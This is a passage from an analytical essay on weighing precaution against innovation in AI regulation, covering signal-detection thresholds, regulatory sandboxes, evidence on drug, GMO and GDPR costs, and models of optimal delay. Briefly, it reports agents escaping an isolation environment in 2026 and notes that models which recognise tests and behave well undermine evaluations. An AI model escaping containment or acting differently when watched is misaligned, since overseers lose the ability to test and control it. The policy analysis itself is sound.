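The disagreement about trade-offs matters most. A supporter of strong precaution can consistently refuse to make trade-offs, but this position is hard to accept in practice. Delivery vans kill people every year and mostly provide convenience, yet few people would give them up. Refusing trade-offs is believable only if "fatal" is reserved for real catastrophes. Peterson's claim to have refuted every version of the principle also seems too broad. The Rio Declaration asks only for cost-effective measures, so a government that follows it does not have to choose the safer act regardless of what it gives up.

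### A threshold for the evidence

The economist Kim Kaivanto accepts trade-offs from the start. His *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025) treats regulation as a problem in signal detection theory, which engineers developed to help radar operators decide whether a blip was an aircraft or noise. The regulator proceeds in five steps:

1. Choose one specific restriction to consider, such as keeping a product off the market. A different restriction would have different costs.
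2. Estimate the extra cost of a false alarm, meaning how much worse it is to restrict a harmless product than to permit it. Then estimate the extra cost of a missed harm, meaning how much worse it is to permit a harmful product than to restrict it. *R* is the first divided by the second.
3. Estimate how likely the product is to be harmful before any tests.
4. Test the product, which gives a score *x*. The scores of harmless products form a bell curve around 0, and those of harmful products form an equally wide one around *d′*. The distance *d′*, measured in standard deviations, shows how well present science can separate the two. If *d′* is 0, a test is no better than tossing a coin.
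5. Restrict the product if its score is above the threshold

*x\** = (1/*d′*) × [ln(*R*) + ln(P(harmless)/P(harmful)) + *d′*²/2]

The formula follows from the rule in the discussion of the innovation principle that restriction is the better choice when *p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, that is, when the odds of harm exceed *R*. A score of *x* multiplies those odds by e to the power (*d′x* − *d′*²/2). Setting the new odds equal to *R* and solving for *x* gives the threshold.

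Suppose 10 per cent of products are harmful and *d′* is 1. These inputs and the results calculated from them are illustrations, not estimates for AI.

| Cost of a missed harm, compared with a false alarm | *R* | *x\** | Harmless products restricted | Harmful products restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1 | 2.7 | 0.35% | 4.5% |
| 9 times as high | 1/9 | 0.5 | 31% | 69% |
| 100 times as high | 1/100 | −1.9 | 97% | 99.8% |

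In the middle row, the threshold is halfway between the two curves. A product with that score is as likely to be harmful as it was before the test, so the odds of harm are still 1 to 9, which equals *R*. In the last row, a product needs a much better score than the typical harmless product to be allowed. Out of 1,000 products, the regulator would restrict about 875 harmless ones so that fewer than one of the 100 harmful ones gets through. Despite the many false alarms, this policy has the lowest expected loss if missing a harmful product is really 100 times as bad as restricting a harmless one.

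Kaivanto thinks a precautionary principle is needed because researchers in many sciences report a danger only if the chance of a false alarm is below 5 per cent, however bad a mistake would be. In the example, a regulator who waited for such a result would catch only 26 per cent of the harmful products. That would be the right policy if missing a harm were about three times as bad as a false alarm, but much too lax if it were 100 times as bad. He calls the principle a patch for this mismatch, and says it would be unnecessary if scientists reported probabilities and regulators combined them with how bad each kind of mistake would be.

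### When to stop waiting

As the damage from missed harms grows, the threshold falls until practically any test result would lead to a restriction. Waiting for the result is then pointless, and Kaivanto identifies this situation with the weak precautionary principle. At the opposite extreme, practically any result would lead to permission, which he identifies with the weak innovation principle. In between, the regulator should wait and monitor. He compares the three situations to red, green and amber lights.

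With finite costs, the regulator never quite reaches either extreme, so Kaivanto has to say how close is close enough. In his illustration, the rates of restriction have to be within 0.004 of the extreme. For a red light, this means that only about 4 in 1,000 harmless products would get a score good enough to be allowed. With 10 per cent of products harmful, the limits are:

| *d′* | Permit without waiting if a missed harm costs less than | Restrict without waiting if it costs more than |
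|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 false alarms | 9 false alarms |
| 0.5 | 2.1 false alarms | 39 false alarms |
| 1 | 0.4 false alarms | 210 false alarms |
| 2 | 0.006 false alarms | 13,000 false alarms |

The limit of 0.004 is arbitrary but not very important. With *d′* at 1, a limit of 0.01 would lower the 210 to about 150, and a limit of 0.001 would raise it to about 330. The share of harmful products matters more. If it were 1 per cent, the 210 would become about 2,300.

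Better science makes it reasonable to wait for evidence in more situations, so the argument for acting without evidence is strongest when the available tests are poor. This matters for AI because models that recognise a test and behave well make it harder to tell safe models from dangerous ones. But uncertainty alone favours neither restriction nor permission, because poor tests are also a reason to permit a model without waiting when missed harms would be fairly minor.

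Poor tests also make disagreements harder to resolve. Suppose one group thinks that a missed harm is 5 times as bad as a false alarm, and another thinks it is 20 times as bad. If *d′* is 1, both should wait for the test, and they will disagree about what to do only if the score is between about −0.3 and 1.1. If neither trusts the test, the first group will demand approval and the second will demand a ban, and no result could change their minds. Kaivanto expects this kind of polarisation wherever the public stops trusting science.

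The decision model also resolves Sunstein's objection, because it counts the dangers of a restriction as part of the damage the restriction does. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of damage and a missed harm does 100. The regulator then learns that banning the hospital model would leave flaws unfixed and do 4 more units of damage, whether or not the model is harmful. A false alarm now does 5 units of damage, and a missed harm does only 96 more than a ban. The threshold rises from −1.9 to −0.3, and the regulator restricts 60 per cent of harmless products instead of 97. The regulator becomes less willing to impose the ban, but the principle does not forbid both banning the model and allowing it.

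Finally, the regulator compares all the restrictions that qualify for a red light and chooses the one with the greatest net benefit, after subtracting the cost of administering it. If none has a positive net benefit, the regulator imposes none. Combinations need their own estimates, since two measures together may cost more or less than the sum of their separate costs.

The weak precautionary and innovation principles are compatible in this model because they apply the same formula to different costs, and no set of costs calls for both. The strong precautionary principle holds that no benefit could ever justify a particular harm. This gives a missed harm infinite cost, so *R* is 0 and the evidence does not matter. The strong innovation principle treats lost innovation the same way, which makes *R* infinite. If a regulator tried to satisfy both, *R* would be infinity divided by infinity, which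 is undefined. The strong precautionary principle therefore does not have to contradict itself in this model, but it does contradict the strong innovation principle.

### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial, often lasting about six months, in which a company can test a product on a small scale before the general rules apply. The regulator may suspend some rules for the trial. Britain's financial regulator popularized the term when it opened a sandbox in 2016. By 2024, 142 sandboxes were open worldwide, in fields ranging from insurance to energy. In May 2024, Britain's medicines regulator opened one called AI Airlock for medical devices that consist of AI software.

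The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required each EU country to have at least one AI sandbox in operation by 2 August 2026, alone or with other countries. A developer can test a system there before selling it, get advice on what the rules require, and use the records of a successful trial to help show that the system complies. Authorities can stop the trial if they find a serious risk that nobody can reduce. The developer remains liable for damage to other people, but authorities may not fine it for infringements during the trial if it follows the agreed plan and their guidance in good faith.

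In Kaivanto's model, a sandbox limits how much damage a harmful product can do, which keeps *R* from becoming extremely small. It also helps the regulator tell harmful products from harmless ones, which raises *d′*. Suppose an AI system decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first, and that in national use a missed harm would be 300 times as bad as a false alarm. With *d′* at 1 and a 10 per cent chance of harm, that means a red light. In a trial at two hospitals where nurses check every decision, a missed harm might be only 30 times as bad, so the regulator can let the trial begin and watch the results. If the trial raises *d′* to 2, the regulator can reconsider national use. The share of harmless systems scoring well enough for national approval would rise from about 1 in 760 to nearly 1 in 4, while only about 3 in 1,000 harmful systems would score that well.

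Kaivanto does not think this works for general-purpose models, and he found no sandbox that explicitly covered them. The regulator would have to list the model's possible uses and the consequences of each mistake, but people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, including carelessly or maliciously, and can combine it with other tools. Models also cross borders easily once people can run them on their own computers. He concludes that a sandbox can test a specific application of a general-purpose model, such as the system for emergency patients, but not the model itself.

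A sandbox keeps *R* moderate only if the product stays inside it, and in the break-ins of 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of an environment that was supposed to isolate them. With a capable agent, a missed harm may therefore be almost as serious during a trial as after release.

But Kaivanto's argument may undermine the case for permitting general-purpose models as well as the case for restricting them. If nobody can estimate the costs of mistakes with these models, a regulator cannot use the formula to choose between the two, but still has to choose. A limited release to known customers under supervision would at least reduce the number of possible uses, even if it did not produce a complete list of costs.

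### Whose numbers

Kaivanto acknowledges that interest groups would fight over every input. Developers have reason to give high estimates of the losses from false alarms, and campaigners have reason to do the same for missed harms. They would also disagree about how well the tests work and how close to an extreme is close enough.

The probability of harm may be the hardest input to defend. In his 2024 article, Sunstein asks whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent, and doubts that anyone has a basis for an answer. He thinks such complete uncertainty is rare in regulation and that officials can usually give at least a range. Kaivanto answers this kind of worry by arguing that the Rio Declaration refers only to a lack of full certainty, which is compatible with a rough probability. This reading is fair, but a rough probability does not always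 settle the decision.

In the power-grid case, the decision can depend heavily on the estimated probability of harm. A successful attack would cost $10 billion, and keeping the model off the market for a year would cost $200 million. Releasing a harmful model would therefore cost $9.8 billion more than withholding it, which is 49 times the cost of withholding a harmless one. Suppose *d′* is 1. If the regulator accepts the more pessimistic experts' estimate of 1 in 100, it should withhold the model if its score is above 1.2. With that threshold, it would withhold about 11 per cent of harmless models and 42 per cent of harmful ones. If it accepts the other experts' estimate of 1 in 10,000, the threshold is 5.8, a score that even a harmful model would almost never reach. The regulator cannot use the formula to decide which experts to believe.

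## What precautionary rules have cost innovation

A regulator who wants to weigh false alarms against missed harms, as in Kaivanto's formula, has to know how much is lost to a false alarm. Economists have measured this fairly well for medicines, less well for privacy rules and hardly at all for AI. They can count the products that companies launched under a rule, but they have to guess how many there would have been without it. The studies differ mainly in how good that guess is.

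### Medicines after 1962

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, made the classic estimate of a precautionary rule's effect on innovation. He studied the 1962 law that required companies to test whether new drugs worked and wait for FDA approval. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with a new active compound each year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman fitted an equation to the years before the law, using prescription numbers, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year for the later period, so he attributed the whole drop to the law.

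Peltzman found that the drugs introduced in 1960–62 held the same share of their markets after four years as after one. Doctors would have stopped prescribing useless drugs by then, which suggests that the drugs lost to the law would have been useful. He estimated that the law cost patients a net $330 million to $400 million a year, in a market of about $5 billion. The article leaves out any gain in safety, although thalidomide was a large part of why Congress acted.

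Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, objected that Peltzman had blamed the law for everything his equation could not explain. Researchers might have used up the easy discoveries of the 1950s. Thalidomide might have frightened companies and doctors regardless of what Congress did, and better methods of detecting side effects made testing more expensive. All of this also applied to Britain, but Britain did not require formal proof that drugs worked until 1971, so they used it as a comparison. The table gives the number of new drugs that each country's industry discovered and introduced per million dollars of research, in 1963 prices.

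| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

By the late 1960s American research was about a sixth as productive as in 1960–61, and British research about a third. After allowing for the British decline, Grabowski and colleagues concluded that the law had raised the cost of a new drug by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, a little over a third of the total increase. They had only two years of British figures from before 1962. Their estimate may also be too low, because British companies wanted to sell in America and Britain had introduced a safety review in 1963. Still, it is more believable than Peltzman's. The law seriously damaged innovation, but it was not the only cause of the decline.

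The cost of a delay also depends on what is being delayed. In *Peltzman Revisited*, the economist Casey Mulligan examined COVID-19 vaccines, whose approval regulators had already sped up. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, he put the cost of a half-year delay at about a trillion dollars in the United States alone, a figure that no average from ordinary drugs would have predicted.

Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happens when a regulator relaxes its rules. The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. In a survey of mostly young companies, approval in the highest-risk class cost $75 million on average, and clearance in the middle class cost $24 million. Rogers compared types of device that the FDA had moved down a class with similar types that it had left alone. After a move from the highest-risk class to the middle, patents and applications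 for new devices rose by 140 to 315 per cent relative to the comparison group. The largest increases came from small firms with little experience of regulation.

Serious injuries did not rise significantly after these moves, and they fell after moves from the middle regulatory class to the lowest. Rogers thinks lawsuits explain the fall. FDA clearance had given manufacturers a defence in court, and losing that defence gave them more reason to be careful. The improvement was concentrated among larger firms, which fits this explanation because a small firm can escape a large claim by going bankrupt.

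The percentage increases look large because the starting numbers were small. Fiedler, in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, gives figures from an earlier version of the study: 15 more patents a year from a base of 8, and 2.3 more new devices from a base of 0.5. He describes the injury results for the moves out of the top class as mixed and somewhat noisy. A bigger problem in applying the study to AI is that the FDA relaxed its rules for devices it already understood, such as soft contact lenses. Rogers warns that relaxing rules while people are still discovering how a device fails can raise the risk. His results are a good argument for ending precautions once the evidence is available, which the European Commission promised to do in 2000, but they offer little evidence about an AI model whose failures nobody has catalogued.

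### Genetically modified crops

Castro and McLaughlin's main example from outside AI is Europe's treatment of genetically modified crops. In their ITIF paper, they claim that bans on these crops raise food prices and greenhouse gas emissions, that delayed approval in African countries led to thousands of deaths from malnutrition, and that European bans severely limited the incomes of small-scale African farmers.

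Europe has only partly restricted genetically modified crops. EU governments blocked new approvals from 1998 to 2004, and since 2015 more than half of them have opted out of letting farmers grow the crops. But European farmers still feed their animals large quantities of imported modified soya.

The claim about prices and emissions is probably right in direction. In 2014 Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies and found that genetically modified crops had raised yields by 22 per cent on average, with larger gains in developing countries. However, the US National Academies found no sign in national statistics in 2016 that the crops had sped up the growth of American yields. Economists at Purdue University estimated the same year that a ban in the United States would raise food prices there by 1 to 2 per cent. In 2022 Emma Kovak, Dan Blaustein-Rejto and Qaim calculated that growing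 the crops in Europe could save 33 million tonnes of emissions a year, equal to 7.5 per cent of what European farming emits. Most of that saving depends on the assumption that higher yields would leave more forest standing elsewhere.

The claim that precautionary rules have led to thousands of deaths rests on models rather than a count. Justus Wesseler and colleagues estimated in 2017 that Kenya could have saved between 440 and 4,000 lives by adopting genetically modified maize in 2006, so the number may be in the thousands or much smaller.

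The claim about African farmers is the weakest. Kym Anderson and Lee Ann Jackson, in research for the World Bank, found that European import barriers only slightly reduced Africa's potential gains from genetically modified crops. African governments would lose far more by banning the crops to please European buyers. Some may have banned them for fear of losing those buyers. If so, Europe's rules did harm indirectly, though African governments overestimated what they stood to lose.

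### Four false alarms out of 88

*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Hansen and Tickner published by the European Environment Agency in 2013, examines how often precaution turned out to be unnecessary. It covers 88 cases that critics had described as overreactions. A case counted as a false alarm only if a government had regulated and later science gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the suspected danger did not exist.

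Four cases passed: 

- the American campaign to vaccinate everyone against swine flu in 1976;
- warning labels on the sweetener saccharin;
- the FDA's reluctance to allow the irradiation of food;
- extra maize that American officials had farmers plant in 1971 against a leaf disease that did not return.

About a third of the 88 cases involved real dangers, such as acid rain. The science on another third was still unsettled. The rest included alarms that never led to regulation and precautions that could have created new risks.

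Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare, but their count does not establish this. If all the unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, the four false alarms would become about 33. It is also very hard to be certain that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. They put precautions that create new risks in a separate category, although Sunstein would regard such precautions as exactly what is wrong with the principle. Their list could include only cases that somebody had noticed, so it leaves out any product that a company abandoned before the public heard of it. The chapter does show that the critics' examples are unreliable, since a third of their supposed false alarms were real risks.

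The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) has the opposite bias, because its editors set out to study missed harms. It covers 14 hazards that governments were slow to control. The first clear warning about asbestos, for example, came in 1898, and the EU's general ban took effect in 2005. The editors also invited industry to submit false alarms but received no suitable ones. Neither collection is a random sample of government decisions, so the ratio of 4 to 14 doesn't show how often regulators err in each direction.

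A precaution can be sensible even if the threat never arrives. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu virus resembling the 1918 virus, and one died. President Ford committed $135 million to vaccinating the whole country. About 40 million people got the vaccine, some died because of the campaign, and the epidemic never came. The 1968 pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented half of such a loss, the money was well spent as long as the chance of a pandemic was above 7 per cent, leaving aside the vaccine's own risks. Officials had reason to think the chance was higher, because every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic.

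They probably committed themselves too early. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The committee never properly discussed this, apparently because a few members decided during a break that distribution would take too long. They may have been right, but they gave up the option of waiting without working out what it was worth.

### What the GDPR did to apps and investors

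The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since May 2018, and economists have studied it more closely than any other digital rule. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new app launches fell by 47 per cent.

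The apps that were never launched matter more than those that were withdrawn. Developers know what their existing apps earn and will withdraw any that earn less than compliance costs, so most of the withdrawn apps probably had few users. But nobody knows in advance which new apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year of launch fell nearly as much as the total, which means the law stopped good apps as well as bad ones. Janßen and colleagues estimate from a model of the market that consumers would in the long run lose 32 per cent of the benefit they get from apps, not counting the value of better privacy.

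The study's main weakness is that it had almost no unaffected group for comparison, because the GDPR covers any app with European users, wherever its developer lives. Google also tightened its own technical requirements for new apps in August 2018. A survey of 650 German developers who were still in business supports the idea that the law was at least partly responsible. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished one.

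Studies of investment have a better comparison group. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared young technology firms in Europe with those in the United States and elsewhere. European firms got fewer deals and less money after the regulation took effect in May 2018, especially if they were new or worked with data. DCI, a research institute that publicised an analysis by Wagman and Jia, put the drop at 26 per cent in monthly deals and 34 per cent in the average amount per deal, but said the long-run effect was unclear.

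A later study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), suggests that distance was a large part of the problem. It found that the number of European deals led by American investors fell by 21 per cent relative to deals in American firms. The fall among European investors was 13 per cent, which was not statistically significant. American investors also joined more deals led by Europeans, presumably because a local partner could judge whether a firm complied. Two of the four economists disclose support from Data Catalyst.

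Comparisons of this kind can exaggerate the damage if money moves from one group to the other. Suppose Europe and America each have 100 deals, and a law moves 10 of Europe's to America. Europe has lost 10 per cent of its deals, but it appears to have fallen 18 per cent behind because it now has 90 to America's 110. The American corporate tax cut that took effect in 2018 may also have widened the gap.

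The GDPR also helped the largest companies for a while. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside services, such as advertising and analytics, that more than 27,000 websites used. A week after the law took effect, the websites used 15 per cent fewer of them for European visitors. They tended to keep the biggest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17 per cent, and Google and Facebook gained relative to smaller rivals. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising.

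These studies provide limited evidence about precaution. Like the Illinois law on face scans, the GDPR protects people's control over their data whether or not anyone is harmed, and it does not make companies wait for a regulator's approval. The studies therefore don't show how often a precautionary AI law would raise false alarms. They are more useful for understanding the effects of fixed costs and vague duties backed by large fines. Jia and colleagues point out that many big platforms announced how they would comply only around the day the GDPR took effect, so small firms that depended on them could not prepare. Developers waiting for the AI Act's technical standards had much the same problem.

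### Putting a price on the AI Act

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, ITIF's sister organisation, estimated that the proposed AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20 per cent. The figures drew on a study for the Commission by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. CEPS had estimated that compliance would cost up to about €29,000 for a system that cost €170,000 to develop, or 17 per cent of the development cost.

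That September, CEPS replied that its work did not support the conclusion. The 17 per cent applied only to high-risk systems, which CEPS expected to be 5 to 15 per cent of all AI systems, and only to companies that did not yet meet any of the law's requirements. If the €31 billion came from applying the cost to all AI, correcting that error would reduce it to between €1.6 billion and €4.7 billion. The Commission's estimate was lower still, at €6,000 to €7,000 per system plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance.

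CEPS made the stronger argument, although it was defending its own study. But all of these figures were forecasts about a draft, made before the rules for general-purpose models. They include the cost of paperwork and testing but not the loss of inventions that never appear. A small company could also pay much more than the average. CEPS estimated that setting up a quality management system from nothing would cost €193,000 to €330,000. The Center for Data Innovation warned that a firm with €10 million in sales could spend €400,000 and lose 40 per cent of its profit. The arithmetic is fair if the firm has a 10 per cent margin and has to build everything from scratch.

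When the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus package in November 2025, it expected the changes to AI, data and cybersecurity rules to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That is less than 0.01% of the EU's output over four years. The estimate cannot show whether the rules hold back innovation, because it counts only the hours and fees that companies would no longer spend on compliance.

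Several AI products have reached the EU later than the United States. Google opened its chatbot Bard to Americans in March 2023 but to EU users only in July, after the Irish privacy regulator had asked for more information. Meta's assistant reached the EU in March 2025, about a year and a half after its American launch. Apple held back its AI features from European iPhones in 2024 and released them the following spring. Google and Meta blamed privacy law, and Apple blamed competition law, not the AI Act. Apple's delay also made less difference to many Europeans because the first French, German, Italian and Spanish versions came out with the European release, so they could not have used the features in their own language any earlier.

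Comparing the size of the American and European AI industries cannot isolate the effect of regulation, though people who blame regulation for Europe's weakness in AI often make this comparison. The two regions differ in other ways, and most of these differences are older than the AI Act. Jia and colleagues note that venture investment over the past decade averaged 0.7 per cent of output in the United States and 0.2 per cent in the EU, and that the United States has had 137 venture funds larger than $1 billion since 2013, while the EU has had 11. European industry also pays two to three times as much for electricity, and European start-ups have to sell in many languages.

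The 2025 investment study deals with this by looking at how the gap changed after May 2018. If Europe had less capital and more expensive energy both before and after that date, those handicaps cannot explain why the gap widened then. The same method would be hard to apply to the AI Act so far, because the Act's duties started at different times, and the 2022 energy crisis and the boom that followed ChatGPT both came while companies were preparing for it. Economists will have a better opportunity once the high-risk duties begin in December 2027. They could then compare software just inside the list of high-risk uses with similar software just outside it, much as Rogers did with medical devices.

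### Whether safety rules pay for themselves

Supporters of precaution reply that good rules help innovation. OECD's *The PP and innovation* gives several versions of this argument. A British government group on risk assessment argued in 2002 that precaution encourages new technology by giving people confidence that somebody is controlling the risks. The European Environment Agency believes that precaution can stimulate innovation, and the European Commission's former in-house think tank called precaution vital when a technology is new.

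Regulation could increase demand for products whose quality buyers cannot judge. If patients distrust all new drugs because some are useless, an agency that removes the useless ones makes the rest easier to sell. But Peltzman ruled out an increase in demand for the drugs that passed the stricter test introduced in 1962. Figures from Grabowski and colleagues also suggest there was none. The average new drug took about 0.09 per cent of the American market in the five years before the law and 0.07 per cent a decade later. Doctors may already have trusted the FDA, which had been checking safety since 1938, so an industry that starts with no regulator might be a fairer test of this idea.

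The evidence on AI consists mostly of what people say they would do. The University of Melbourne and KPMG published a survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries in 2025, in which 83 per cent said they would be more willing to trust an AI system with assurances such as human oversight or independent checks. Yet more than a billion people already use AI without most of those assurances. Trust probably matters more to a hospital choosing software than to someone asking a chatbot for a recipe.

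There is better evidence that rules can steer research in a useful direction. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which protect cured meat from botulism, can form substances that cause cancer. In 1978 American officials stopped short of a ban and required bacon to contain less nitrite, together with an additive that blocks the reaction. Hansen and Tickner report that within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon had no measurable amount of these substances. Manufacturers then changed how they cured other meats, and the remaining nitrite fell to a fifth of its former level with no loss of protection. Rogers, however, found that research on safety increased when FDA clearance no longer protected companies. A rule that tells companies what to achieve, or makes them pay for failures, may do more for useful research than one that makes them wait for permission.

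### Who bears the cost

Compliance is mostly a fixed cost, so it burdens small firms and sometimes gives large ones an advantage. A quality management system costing €330,000 takes 3.3 per cent of a year's sales at a company that sells €10 million, but a negligible share at Google. Exempting small companies helps, as California's SB 53 largely does, but it also carries a risk because a small company could build something dangerous.

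Delay hurts a frontier developer far more than paperwork does. Suppose a regulator holds back one company's model for a month, and the company would have earned €300 million from it. If customers can use a rival's model that is nearly as good, the public loses only the small difference in quality, and much of the €300 million goes to the rival. If the regulator holds back every developer's new models for that month, no rival can offer a substitute and the public loses the whole improvement. A developer's estimate of its own losses is therefore a poor measure of the public's loss, and can be too high or too low.

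More innovation is also not always better for the public. Mulligan found that making it easier to sell generic drugs discouraged the invention of new ones, but that patients gained more from the lower prices than they lost. Rogers found that patients also gained from looser rules on medical devices, in this case without a loss of innovation. When the FDA moved simple devices to its lowest regulatory class, the price of outpatient procedures that used them fell by 32 per cent. Established manufacturers presumably disliked this, but patients benefited.

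Developers who give their models away are the hardest to fit into such estimates. They may have no revenue from a model to pay for compliance, and they cannot monitor users who run it on their own computers. The AI Act exempts open models from some of the documentation unless they pose a systemic risk. Even so, Meta's licence for the Llama models that process images, released in September 2024, excluded people and companies based in the EU, and Meta blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. If a university in Milan would have built on such a model, its loss appears in no accounts because the model was free. Estimates based on sales or investment will therefore understate what the public loses when open models become unavailable. They also omit any harm avoided if one of those models would have been dangerous.

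## How long a delay is worth its cost

Estimates of lost medicines or apps cannot determine how long to hold back a frontier AI model, because they leave out the catastrophe that the delay might prevent. Since 2021, a few economists and philosophers have built models that weigh the lost benefits against that catastrophe. Most of the inputs are guesses, so the models are more useful for identifying which assumptions underlie people's disagreements than for deciding how long to wait.

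### How much risk growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023; journal version 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how large a chance of human extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. In his simpler model, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. A typical American values a year of life at about $250,000, or six times what the average person consumes in a year, so a 1 per cent chance of losing it is as bad as losing 6 per cent of consumption. That is less than the 10 per cent gain, so society should go ahead. But people value their lives more as they get richer, and society should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. If the risk is 2 per cent a year, the loss is equivalent to 12 per cent of consumption and society should never start.

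How soon society should stop using the AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. Economists measure this by relative risk aversion. If it is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and society should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich and accepting a one in three chance of extinction. If it is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, having become 57 per cent richer and accepted a 4 per cent chance of extinction.

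The results differ so much because well-being has a ceiling when risk aversion is above 1. With risk aversion at 2, the average American's well-being is 6 on Jones's scale, and no amount of money could raise it above 7. Even infinite wealth would justify at most a 1 in 7 chance of extinction. In Jones's fuller model the limit is half that, about 7 per cent, because ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year would bring part of the gain anyway.

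In the fuller model, society takes the risk only once, and AI may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that society should accept.

| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
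| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Longer lives make such a difference because the value of extra years of life has no upper limit in this model. Even after discounting for the future, halving the death rate makes a life worth about a third more, and a gamble that would add a third to the value of everything is worth taking if the chance of losing it all is below 25 per cent. So unless risk aversion is close to 1, someone who expects AI mainly to make people richer should accept a risk of a few per cent at most, while someone who expects it to double the human lifespan should accept far more. Some disagreements about AI risk may therefore come from different expectations about how much AI will improve medicine.

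Jones treats the risk as fixed and compares using AI at once with never using it, though he acknowledges that waiting may be best while safety research lowers the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects the comparison of AI to a roll of the dice with fixed odds, because the danger depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) added pauses to Jones's model. Houlden later found an error in his code, and in the corrected version a pause was the best choice in some cases.

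### Learning while adoption is slow

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Acemoglu and Lensman ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be disastrous. In their model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the disaster comes, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that pupils were learning less. This is the earlier argument about option value, except that people learn about the danger gradually.

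In their numerical example, there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, and it would take 20 years on average to arrive. The chance that a disaster is still to come falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without one and 3 per cent after 40. If the disaster happened, half of the sectors that had adopted the technology would be unable to stop using it, and the damage in each of these would be one to five times its output. If the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, their formula implies that about 3 per cent of sectors should be using it after 20 years, 29 per cent after 30 and 78 per cent after 40, starting with the least dangerous.

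A better technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. If it adds 1.8 percentage points to growth, full adoption should take almost 60 years instead of about 40. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses relatively little of it. The opposite is true if the damage in a sector would be smaller than what the technology produces there.

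Companies would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first, since spreading disinformation can be profitable for a social media platform while being disastrous for a democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman propose, as one remedy, keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough and letting the other sectors decide for themselves. They consider the AI Act's treatment of high-risk uses similar.

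The main weakness of Acemoglu and Lensman's model is its assumption that people learn about the danger just by waiting, whether or not anyone uses the technology. They concede that early use might teach people more, or might add to the risk. The break-ins of 2026 happened while developers were running the agents, and nobody would have learned how the agents behave if a delay had kept them switched off. The formula also works only if the economy grows more slowly than the rate at which people discount the future, here 4 per cent a year, so it does not cover the 10 per cent growth that Jones considers.

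### The deaths that a delay would not prevent

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose reasoning about loss of control Druzin and colleagues rely on, argues against long delays. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), he points out that 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He thinks building it is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics use.

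His first calculation starts from the average remaining life of people alive today, which is about 40 years. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it at once would therefore lengthen the average remaining life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent, since a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years. If superintelligence would raise the average only to 60 years, that chance would have to be below 33 per cent.

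The 97 per cent figure is not a recommendation. By the same arithmetic, a policy that was certain to kill 97 of every 100 people and gave the other three 1,400 years each would also count as an improvement, but hardly anyone would agree to it. Bostrom then considers models in which extra years are worth less to people who already have many, and in which waiting makes the launch safer.

In the basic version with waiting, the best time to launch is when another year of safety research would no longer save more life than people lose by dying in the meantime. The best wait in years is

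*t\** = (1/*r*) × ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

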